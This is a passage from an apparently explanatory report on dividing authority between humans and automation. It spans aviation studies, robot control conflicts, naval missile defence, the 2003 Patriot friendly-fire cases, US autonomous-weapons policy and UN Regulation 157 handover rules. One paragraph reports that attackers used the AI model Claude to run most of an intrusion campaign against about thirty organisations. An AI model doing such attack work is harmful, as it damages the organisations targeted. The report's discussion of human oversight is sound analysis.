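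Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary switching improved trust, with an effect size of 0.34, but the aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced sessions. The evidence comes mainly from where the aviators looked. They spent less time looking at automated tasks in the voluntary sessions, although only the difference for the fuel task was significant after correction for multiple tests. Looking less at an automated task can indicate trust or complacency. Some checking was sensible because the automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80% on the fuel task.

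Unless the published averages contain an error, the data from Vogl and colleagues do not support hiding the panel. They conclude that the panel raised workload, with an effect size of 0.35, and recommend hiding such information by default in demanding operations. But their averages show better multitasking with the panel than without it, and almost no change in self-rated workload. They also conclude that hiding the panel helped aviators anticipate what would come next, although scores for this were much higher when it was visible.

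Voluntary switching did not significantly affect overall workload in this experiment, while user control clearly increased it in Bailey and colleagues' study. The tasks and participants differed, but a likely reason is that the aviators received suggestions and did not have to work out when to switch. If so, asking people to confirm a switch keeps most of the benefit of involving them without adding much workload.

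A real system would have to estimate workload from noisy signals, so it would sometimes suggest a switch at the wrong time. An aviator can ignore a bad suggestion but not a bad forced switch, so voluntary switching may be even more valuable outside the laboratory. But the aviators in the experiment were alert and always able to respond, so it did not test machine-started switching when it would be most useful, which is when the person cannot respond.

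### When human and machine compete for control

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a system in which either the operator or the software could start a switch. The operator could drive the robot with a joypad or give it a destination and let it find its own way. The software could switch between these two modes, in either direction, whenever the robot was making poor progress.

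To measure progress, the software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose if there were no obstacles missing from the map. In the first version, it smoothed the difference $e_t$ by calculating

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

and switched modes when $E_t$ exceeded 0.07 metres per second. Chiou and colleagues had chosen both the smoothing and the threshold to match, as closely as possible, the moments when operators in an earlier experiment had switched for themselves. In a pilot test, the software still switched far too often.

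The new version replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, which treats an error as small, medium or large to some degree instead of using a sharp cut-off. It also took some account of context by not switching while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably trying to get out of trouble.

In simulation, this version improved navigation compared with leaving every switch to the operator. Operators also performed better on a second task and had a lower workload. This supports the view that people don't always ask for help when it would benefit them. But when Chiou and colleagues moved to a physical robot, they found two major problems. The software didn't account for context well enough, and it conflicted with the operator over control.

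The two problems can be closely related. Imagine that an operator stops the robot to look at a possible survivor. The error is now at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, since the robot is not moving towards its goal. If the smoothed error starts from zero, the first version of the software will switch after 20 readings, because

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.94^{20}) \approx 0.071.$$

The robot drives on, and the operator has to take back control. If the operator stops again to keep looking, the same thing can happen.

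More smoothing would delay each switch but would not end the conflict. Hysteresis would not end it either, because the signal here is steady and the operator has a different goal. The design assumes that the operator will accept a switch started by the software, but an operator with a good reason to stop will not accept it.

Inagaki recounts that researchers on a US Air Force project in the 1970s found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. They wanted to avoid such conflicts, which helped lead them to adaptive automation, the idea of changing the division of work during operation.

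Software could treat an override as evidence that its assessment of the situation was wrong. After the operator takes back control, the software would then need a new reason to switch again, not just the same lack of progress. Banning machine-started switches for a minute after an override would also stop the operator and software from repeatedly taking control from each other, but it would leave the operator without help if something new went wrong. Some disagreements don't need a switch. On some aircraft, a pilot who is dissatisfied with the autopilot's manoeuvre can add force to the controls while the autopilot stays on.

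### Authority when only seconds remain

The case for machine authority is strongest when a person may not be able to decide in time. Inagaki argues that qualitative discussion can't solve the problem of authority, which requires mathematical models, simulations and experiments. The example of an aborted take-off below shows how a probabilistic model can help. The model is simplified, uses invented numbers and is not Inagaki's own.

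Every take-off has a decision speed, V1. The crew can stop on the remaining runway if they begin braking before the aircraft reaches V1, but after that they must continue. Suppose an alarm reports an engine failure shortly before V1. Let $q$ be the probability that the alarm is right, $F$ the harm of aborting on a false alarm, $M$ the harm of continuing after a real failure, and $d$ the probability that the pilot has not decided when the aircraft reaches V1.

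To give the human side a fair chance, assume that a pilot who decides in time always decides correctly. A pilot who doesn't decide in time continues the take-off by default, which does harm only if the alarm was right. The expected harm of leaving the decision to the pilot is then $dqM$. A machine that aborts after every alarm does harm only when the alarm is false, so its expected harm is $(1-q)F$. Machine authority is better when

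$$dqM > (1-q)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{(1-q)F}{qM}.$$

Suppose wrongly continuing is twice as harmful as wrongly aborting, so $M = 2$ and $F = 1$. Suppose also that half of all pilots decide within two seconds and that decision times follow a log-normal distribution with $\sigma = 0.5$. The table compares an alarm that is right 90% of the time with one that is right half the time.

| Time left before V1 | Chance that the pilot is too late | Harm with pilot, 90% alarm (machine: 0.10) | Harm with pilot, 50% alarm (machine: 0.50) |
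|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 92% | 1.65 | 0.92 |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 21% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 seconds | 8% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 5 seconds | 3% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With the more reliable alarm, the pilot should have authority until about 4.4 seconds remain, and the machine should have it after that. With the less reliable alarm, authority should pass to the machine when two seconds remain. A rule that always gives authority to the pilot, or always to the machine, would therefore be wrong for part of the take-off, even with the same pilot and alarm.

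The result depends heavily on $q$, which must be the alarm's reliability in the situation at hand. An alarm that is usually right may be much less reliable during a take-off with unusual vibration, for example. The result depends just as much on the relative harms. If wrongly aborting were as harmful as wrongly continuing, then with the 90% alarm, the machine should take over only if the pilot were more than 11% likely to be late, instead of about 6%.

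The model assumes that a pilot who decides in time is always right, which favours human authority, since people make mistakes under pressure. It also assumes that the machine will carry out the abort correctly, which favours the machine. Decision times are fixed in the model, although pilots might decide more slowly if they expected the machine to act for them, or faster after training.

A machine that acted only as a backup would do better than either party alone. If it waited until V1 and then aborted only if the pilot had not decided, its expected harm would be $d(1-q)F$. This is below $dqM$ whenever $qM > (1-q)F$, which is the condition for veto mode. However, the machine cannot distinguish a pilot who has correctly decided to continue from one who is still undecided, because neither touches the brakes. The pilot therefore needs a way to signal a decision to continue. Otherwise, the machine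 would abort take-offs that the pilot had rightly decided to continue.

### Who should start each kind of switch

The best choice depends on the direction of the switch and the time available.

| Switch | Condition | Who should start it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising automation | The human has time to respond | The machine suggests it and the human confirms |
| Raising automation | The human is too late or unable to respond | The machine, if acting is likely to do less harm than waiting |
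| Lowering automation | The automation can continue | The human, with a prompt from the machine if needed |
| Lowering automation | The automation is reaching its limits | The machine, with as much warning as possible |

It makes sense for the machine to detect when more automation is needed, because monitoring one's own performance takes attention and people may not ask for help soon enough. If there is time, asking the human to confirm the switch makes them more likely to know which mode the system is in. The human should still be able to start a switch without a suggestion, since people may know about problems that the machine can't detect.

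If the human can't respond in time, the machine should act on its own only when a calculation like the take-off model favours acting. Acting is easiest to justify when it completes something the human has clearly chosen to do. An example is Inagaki's proposal to retract the speed brakes automatically when the pilot applies maximum thrust, since the extended brakes reflect an earlier intention that conflicts with the pilot's new one.

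The human's readiness matters most when automation is being lowered, and the machine usually can't measure it well. A person who starts the return at least knows they are about to take control, though they may misjudge how ready they are. Montgomery's students kept the automation on longer when they were responsible for ending it, so leaving the return entirely to people risks making them dependent on the machine. A prompt can reduce this risk without forcing the switch.

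The evidence for letting the human start the return to manual control is modest. It comes mainly from Montgomery's comparison of mode errors, because Bailey and colleagues did not let participants choose when to return, and Vogl and colleagues changed who started the switch in both directions at once. All three studies used short sessions on desktop tasks, and none tested a return forced by failing automation.

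When the automation can't continue, the machine has to start the return to human control, but it can often do so before it reaches its limits. For example, if a car's map shows that the automated section of a motorway ends in two kilometres, the car can alert the driver now instead of in the last few seconds, so that the driver can choose a quiet moment to take over.

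## When an attack leaves less time than a person needs

A car can warn its driver two kilometres before a motorway section ends because the end is at a fixed place, but an attacker tries to give no warning. Steps that no operator can speed up, such as an interceptor's flight, also take up part of the time available for defence. If the remaining time is shorter than a person needs, someone has to decide in advance what the machine will do when nobody has responded.

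### A time budget for defending a ship

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, and the ship must stop it before it comes within 2 km. Identifying the missile takes 10 seconds, and the interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach it. If the missile flies at $v$ metres per second, the time left for a person to decide is

$$t = \frac{18{,}000}{v} - 10 - 20.$$

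| Missile speed | Total time | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 450 m/s | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 600 m/s | 30 seconds | None |
| 900 m/s | 20 seconds | None (10 seconds short) |

At 900 m/s, the interceptor's flight uses up the whole time budget. Even a fully automatic system would be 10 seconds short, so this equipment cannot stop the missile in consent mode or any other. If better equipment cut identification to 3 seconds and the interceptor's flight to 12, an automatic system could stop the missile with 5 seconds to spare, too little for most people to make a decision.

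Earlier detection would help, but the horizon hides a missile flying low over the sea. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile at a height of 5 metres only within about 28 km. Against the 900 m/s missile, the extra distance adds less than nine seconds. To give a person 30 seconds with the original equipment, the ship would have to detect the missile 56 km away, which would require a radar on an aircraft or some other distant sensor.

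An operator facing several missiles at once runs out of time sooner. If each decision takes 8 seconds, an operator with 30 seconds can deal with three missiles in sequence, but the fourth decision comes 2 seconds too late. This estimate is optimistic because real decision times vary. If they follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 8 seconds and $\sigma = 0.5$, the chance of finishing within 30 seconds is about 94% for two decisions, 68% for three and 28% for four. An attacker can therefore defeat consent mode by firing more missiles, without needing faster ones.

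The 30 seconds also have a price. Suppose that an interceptor hits 70% of the time and that the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether it has missed. To leave time for a second attempt at the 300 m/s missile, the operator must decide within

$$60 - 10 - 20 - 5 - 20 = 5 \text{ seconds}.$$

Two attempts stop the missile 91% of the time if their failures are independent. An operator who uses the full 30 seconds therefore lowers the chance of stopping it from 91% to 70%. The ship could fire two interceptors at once instead, but it carries a limited number of them.

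### What a veto is worth

With the same distribution of response times, the share of intended vetoes that arrive within a veto window of $w$ seconds is

$$P(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(w/8)}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Veto window | Intended vetoes that arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17% |
| 8 seconds | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 67% |
| 15 seconds | 90% |
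| 20 seconds | 97% |

Cutting the operator's window from 15 seconds to 5 reduces the time by two-thirds but the protection by about four-fifths. The difference is easy to miss in a description of the system because the operator has a button to press in both cases.

To veto an engagement deliberately, the operator must also see that something is wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 planned engagements are mistakes and that the operator would recognise 12 of them. The operator would stop about 11 of the 20 mistakes with a 15-second window, but only 2 with a 5-second window, so 18 would go ahead.

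Operators can also veto shots they should have allowed. If they wrongly try to stop 1% of the other 980 engagements, about 9 of these vetoes will be made in time with a 15-second window. The veto then prevents 11 wrong shots but leaves 9 real missiles unopposed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to be hit than to shoot at the wrong target, and on whether the ship has another defence. A longer window is therefore useful only if operators have enough information to distinguish real missiles from wrong targets.

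### The Dutch naval design

The workload model that de Greef and Arciszewski tested on students and navy crews is part of a larger design for a warship's command centre. In this design, the computer assesses every track, including those the operator is handling. To raise automation for one of those tracks, the ship starts using the computer's existing assessment without waiting for new input from the operator.

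The design has four levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its assessment when the operator asks for it |
| Consent | Warns the operator when their assessments differ |
| Veto | Acts on its own assessment and alerts the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

At the "consent" level, the computer only points out disagreements, whereas in consent mode it asks for approval to act. The crew can divide the work by task and by track. For example, an operator might handle the few ambiguous aircraft while the computer identifies routine traffic.

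When the operator is overloaded, the computer takes over the tasks that the operator can give up with the least loss of situation awareness, and returns them when the situation calms down.

An operator who isn't overloaded can still miss a single target because of distraction, tunnel vision or reluctance to make a serious decision. For these cases the design relies on range triggers, such as an unengaged missile crossing a set distance from the ship. Each weapon also has a minimum range inside which it can't be used. De Greef and Arciszewski treat this help as a safety net that would ideally never be needed.

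A range trigger must account for the missile's speed. In the ship example, the interceptor must leave 20 seconds before the missile reaches 2 km. The ship must therefore launch it by the time the missile is 8 km away if the missile flies at 300 m/s, or 11 km away if it flies at 450 m/s. A trigger fixed at 8 km would fire almost 7 seconds too late against the faster missile.

The experiments provide little evidence about this safety net. The adaptive system helped the eight navy participants without changing their ratings of workload or trust, but it responded mainly to their performance, and the student experiment tested only the workload model. De Greef and Arciszewski report no separate test of the range triggers, so the results don't show how often the triggers would activate wrongly or whether an operator could stop them in time.

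Researchers at TNO, the Dutch research organisation where de Greef and Arciszewski worked, have extended this research to uncrewed boats. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) built interfaces for two of the eight levels in their framework. At one level, the operator chose among tasks the automation proposed. At the other, the operator set goals, and the automation generated and carried out the tasks. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither level was clearly better throughout.

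Van Tuijn and colleagues then combined the levels of automation. The automation gathers and interprets information, ranks the possible actions, and can carry out routine manoeuvres. Safety-critical actions need human approval, and designers can lock some of them so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. Two more experts preferred this mixture to a single level for everything. Four experts are too few to show that the mixture works, and none of the evaluations measured whether people made better decisions. The researchers also list confusion about who is in control as a disadvantage.

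Their description contains an example of that confusion. In the detailed version of the design, an action under "human-approved execution" goes ahead either after explicit approval or when a visible veto interval runs out, which is veto mode. The same goes for the framework's level 4, which van Tuijn and colleagues classify as having the human "in the loop". A buyer who wants a person to approve every dangerous action should therefore ask whether the action goes ahead when the veto interval runs out.

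### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March, and both of its crew died. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

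The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft seemed to be heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

A person therefore made the decision and had more time than most of the veto windows in the table allow. But the crew lacked independent information. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's view of the surrounding air traffic. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its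 flight path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this secondary account is right, the order was a mode error, because in a mode that required a person to fire, it would only have prepared the launchers.

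The two cases call for different remedies. Requiring a human to approve each launch might have saved the F/A-18, but the people who fired on the Tornado had already approved the launch. They needed better information about the airspace, or a reason to wait a few more seconds.

The US Defense Science Board (2005), in *Patriot System Performance*, traced part of the problem to Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq. There, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many friendly aircraft and dozens of batteries tracking them, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

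### Default action and default inaction

Veto mode is preferable to consent mode when $gB > (1-g)H$, which leads to different defaults for strikes and defences. Delaying a planned strike usually means losing only an opportunity, while a wrong strike can kill people and can't be undone. The benefit $B$ of a right action is therefore small compared with the harm $H$ of a wrong one, so the machine should not act without approval.

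When a ship is defending itself, $B$ is the benefit of not being hit. If being hit is ten times as bad as shooting at the wrong target, then firing when the operator hasn't answered is better than holding fire whenever more than one in eleven unanswered alarms is real. Holding fire until someone answers is therefore a safe default for a strike, but it may be fatal when the ship is under attack.

The share of alarms that are real depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and missiles in the sky. Suppose that a system makes a million observations of friendly aircraft and nine of missiles, and recognises every missile. If it mistakes one friendly observation in 100,000 for a missile, it gives 10 false alarms, and 47% of its alarms are real. If it makes ten times as many mistakes, only about 8% are real, which is just below one in eleven, so holding fire becomes the better default. It could therefore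 be right to let the same software fire automatically during a missile barrage but not a week later, when few missiles are in the air.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that inaction should be the default. He points out that nobody has really authorised an action if a machine can finish it before a person has time to intervene. The machine should therefore pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if approval doesn't arrive. A mechanism outside the AI system should enforce this, because an attacker who can manipulate the system's inputs may also be able to make it treat an unapproved action as approved.

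Oktenli would let machines reposition themselves or collect more sensor data on their own, but require a person to approve a strike near protected civilian buildings. His examples of high stakes are all harms caused by acting, but a ship's crew can also suffer irreversible harm because a machine didn't fire. If the machine had to abandon every high-stakes action that no one had approved, the ship would be easy to attack. His proposal of separate enforcement still applies to defence. An outside mechanism could check, for example, that the target is fast enough and close enough for automatic fire, and that it isn't in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft.

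People can also make the decision before the engagement. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. They prefer *mission command*, a tradition dating back to the Prussian army, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to act within them. Under this approach, the ship's captain would decide in a calm moment which targets the system may fire at without further approval.

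Deciding in advance solves the problem of time, but the captain has to foresee the situation. Patriot's procedures were also decided in advance, but for a war with many more missiles. Treating a machine as a subordinate is also difficult because mission command relies on trust, shared understanding and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A human subordinate may notice that the commander's assumptions no longer hold, but a machine can detect this only if someone has designed it to check.

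Permission for automatic fire should therefore be narrow and should expire. Such a machine permission is a set of actions that software may carry out without fresh human input. A captain might allow automatic fire for 30 minutes, in one direction and against targets above a certain speed, and then have to renew the permission. If a friendly aircraft is due to pass through that sector, the captain can withdraw the permission early.

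In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on hypersonic weapons for a NATO conference, Cowen and Williams (2021) would reserve automatic action for cases when almost no time is left. Otherwise they recommend management by consent, because it keeps operators active and makes them less likely to accept whatever the machine proposes. They also want automation to show how much it is doing to compensate for a problem, so that its failure doesn't come as a surprise. For instance, an uncrewed boat with weed in its propeller might hold its position by increasing engine power, and the operator should see the power rising before the boat starts to drift. The essay proposes experiments but reports none, so it provides no evidence on how little time should justify automatic action.

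The time budget gives one way to set that point. With the response times assumed above, 95% of operators answer within about 18 seconds. If the missile flies at 300 m/s, the operator has 30 seconds to decide and will almost always answer before the last useful launch. The machine can ask for approval and fire without it only if the operator still hasn't answered when the missile is 8 km away. This is veto mode with a long window, and the operator needs a clear way to order the system to hold fire. Otherwise, as in the take-off example based on Inagaki's argument, the machine can't distinguish a decision not to act from no decision. At 450 m/s, the 10 seconds available are enough for only about two-thirds of operators. At higher speeds, the useful human decision is whether to permit automatic fire, and it has to be made before any missile appears.

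Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that adding a person can make a system more dangerous. For example, F/A-18 pilots taking off by catapult from an aircraft carrier are instructed to keep their hands off the stick and watch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine despite contrary evidence, and thinks a human who is in the loop in name only provides false reassurance.

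The Tornado case supports her warning. The catapult example applies less well to air defence, because a launch happens under known conditions and nobody is trying to deceive the computer. An attacker may imitate a friendly aircraft or cause the system to fire at one, and it may take a person with other sources of information to notice.

### What the US directive requires

US policy combines these positions. Its main rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Hepworth and colleagues quote its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive sets conditions for such weapons instead of banning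 them.

Among other conditions, a system must complete an engagement within the timeframe, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its interface must show the system's status, make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A display would probably break these rules if it left a crew unsure whether making the launchers ready would fire them.

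The directive requires a system to stop only when it can't stay within its limits, while Oktenli's default applies whenever approval is missing. A ship's defence that fires automatically within limits the captain has set could therefore meet the directive's rule but not Oktenli's.

Senior officials must generally approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive makes an exception for defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks", the two kinds of attack that use up the operator's time in the ship example. The exception covers operator-supervised systems that protect crewed platforms or occupied installations from objects such as missiles. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Systems under either exception skip the senior review but must still follow the rules on human judgment, testing and interfaces.

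The exception depends on how the military intends to use a system. A battery meant for use only against missiles can still hit a crewed aircraft that it misclassifies, as happened in 2003. The safety of an exempt system therefore depends heavily on testing, and the directive calls for tests under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt.

The latest update dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a revision is due. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but press coverage up to early October did not report a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, according to Associated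 Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

Other documents from 2026 suggest a move towards veto mode. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April. It contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because the official was describing present practice and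 the doctrine describes future systems. But the doctrine covers the choice of targets in general, where waiting is often safe, so speed is a much weaker argument for automation there than in defending a ship.

A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo speeds up the approval of equipment but doesn't change the rules for using it.

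### Attacks on computer networks

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, although attacks on computers can leave even less time for a decision. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did most of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Anthropic reported that at the peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. At three requests a second, 24 more would arrive while a defender spent 8 seconds on one decision. The time available for defence depends on how long the attackers need to get from the first detectable sign to serious damage, not on the request rate, and a fast attack may still need hours to find anything valuable. But a defender can't approve responses one request at a time. Software has to block some actions by default, which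 is easier to justify than automatic missile fire because the defender can usually reconnect a computer or restore an account after a false alarm. The exceptions are systems that are dangerous to interrupt, such as the controls of a power station or the equipment in an operating theatre.

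## Procedures for handing control to a human

Most handovers allow more time than an attack does. A good procedure uses that time to take the person through the early stages of a takeover while the machine is still in control, leaving less to do after the transfer.

### The handover sequence

A full handover to a human has eight steps. The table shows which stage of the return cost each step reduces and roughly how long the step takes in a car.

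| Step | Stage it helps with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Noticing, and leaving the current task | Seconds to minutes before the transfer |
| Reason for the handover | Rebuilding situation awareness | 1 to 2 seconds to read or hear |
| Information for the next decision | Rebuilding situation awareness, and deciding | A few seconds |
| Check that the person is ready | All the stages before acting, by delaying the transfer until they are done | None, if the car checks all the time |
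| Positive acceptance | Acting, by making clear who has control | About 1 second |
| Transfer | Acting | Less than 1 second |
| Period of machine support | Settling | Up to about 25 seconds |
| Fallback state if nobody accepts | None, but it limits the harm when a person never completes them | 14 to 19 seconds to reach |

Most of these times are rough estimates. The 25 seconds is the difference between the times Schwarz cites for taking back control and for steadying the car. The time for the fallback state follows from the UN rules described below.

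The first five steps happen while the machine is still in control, so they add little to the cost of restoring human control unless time is short. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots before any of these steps had happened.

### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding rules for most of this sequence. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a vehicle and control its speed for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

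**Warning.** The car asks the driver to take over with a *transition demand*. If it detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand immediately. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Normally the car must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed $v$ until then, the demand must come at least this far ahead:

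$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

| Speed | Minimum distance | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 metres | 14 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 374 metres | 17 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 524 metres | 19 seconds |

Under the regulation, the demand to take over must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car must also show the system's status and any failure that affects it. The regulation's list of required information includes the reason for the demand only if that reason is a failure. A driver told to take over may therefore have to look at the road to find out that, for example, the right-hand lane is closed ahead.

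The rules do more to help the driver leave another task. As soon as the demand starts, the car must shut down any film or game on its own screens. It can't shut down a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices caused the longest delay in the experiments Zhang and colleagues reviewed. The car must also operate the wipers, lights and demister as needed so the driver can see out.

The car must continuously monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. To detect a driver who is asleep or otherwise unable to respond, it looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. If fewer than two kinds of sign have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car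 must issue a transition demand.

A driver who falls asleep just after passing both checks could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the demand, and normally for at least ten more before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h the car would travel about 2 kilometres in that time. This is not dangerous in itself because the automation is still driving, but the car could issue a demand for another reason while the driver is asleep.

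**Acceptance and transfer.** During a transition demand, the driver can take control by holding the wheel while the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead or looking in the mirrors counts as attentive. The driver can also take control by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the automation keeps steering. In many driving experiments, the same press would have counted as a takeover.

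Once the driver has control, the car must not switch automatically to a simpler system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This should prevent some mode errors, because the driver doesn't have to work out which functions are still on. The car may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver gets used to steering again. The regulation doesn't require this, even though much of the difficulty of returning to manual driving seems to come while the driver is readjusting. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on.

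If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover demand, the car must intensify it within 4 seconds, adding a vibration if there wasn't one already. After at least 10 seconds, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, in which it turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder, because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. Once the car has stopped, the driver must restart the engine before using the system again. Like a long dwell time, this prevents a driver who keeps ignoring demands from switching the automation straight back on.

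Almost all drivers start to respond within ten seconds. Under the log-normal estimate of takeover times used earlier, about one in 600 would not, and the minimum-risk manoeuvre protects them. It does less for a driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds, looks at the road and is given control before understanding the traffic, because the car can check where drivers are looking but not what they have understood.

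These rules come from the version in force since January 2023. Later amendments deal mostly with other matters. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports in *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) that one amendment the UN adopted in 2025 clarifies the wording on engine restarts and limits lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. In January 2026 a UN working party discussed adapting Regulation 157 and ten others to new UN rules for automated driving systems. S&P Global reports that the new rules involve changes to about 90 regulations and also cover vehicles without traditional driver controls.

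In September 2026 the working party approved two more drafts for a vote in March 2027. One concerns manufacturers' safety management. The other, *Proposal for a Supplement to the original version* (2026), from the trade associations of car makers (OICA) and suppliers (CLEPA), concerns approval of systems that drivers can use in several countries. The published summaries of these amendments mention no change to the handover times.

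### When to warn

An early warning lets people finish what they are doing, but the machine's predictions are less certain that far ahead, so more of the warnings are unnecessary. Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues point out in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes* that warning too early can produce a "cry-wolf effect", in which people stop taking the warnings seriously.

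The costs from the earlier switching example give a rough idea of how many unnecessary warnings are acceptable. There, a return of control cost 12 units, or 3 if the operator could take over in a quiet period. Suppose that a warning makes the difference between the two, and that the interruption costs 1 unit whether or not a takeover follows. If a share $q$ of warnings lead to a takeover, warning is worthwhile when

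$$9q > 1.$$

More than one warning in nine must therefore be right. The threshold rises if people start to ignore the warnings, because each warning then saves less.

A designer can reduce this problem by separating the early notice from the demand to take over. With a notice such as "Roadworks possible in 3 km", the driver only has to be prepared, so a false alarm does little harm. The demand can wait until the need for it is more certain, as long as there is still time for the driver to respond and for the car to stop if they don't.

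Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested whether a machine should hand over control immediately after a fault. The 15 participants were mostly students and included one pilot. On a desktop simulator, an autopilot kept the nose of an aircraft on a moving target until a fault made the aircraft slow to respond. A sound then signalled the participant to take over with a joystick.

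The researchers compared an immediate alert and a late one with an alert based on how much control the autopilot had left. If $u$ is the autopilot's control input and $u_{\max}$ the most that the control surfaces can deliver, the remaining capacity is

$$c = 1 - \frac{|u|}{u_{\max}}.$$

The alert sounded when this capacity began to change unusually fast, at a rate about three standard deviations from normal. The researchers calculated the timing in advance, so everyone heard the alert 1.1 seconds after the fault.

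| | Autopilot only | Immediate alert | Capacity-based alert | Late alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after the fault (seconds) | No alert | 0 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Tracking error | 478 | 354 | 348 | 383 |
| Rise in error after the fault | Not reported | 82 | 26 | 216 |

The late alert led to the worst tracking of the three. The capacity-based alert did slightly better than the immediate one, but not significantly. Its advantage is clearer in the rise in error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. With the late alert, however, the failing autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault. That is a real drawback of waiting, but it isn't evidence that the transfer itself was rougher.

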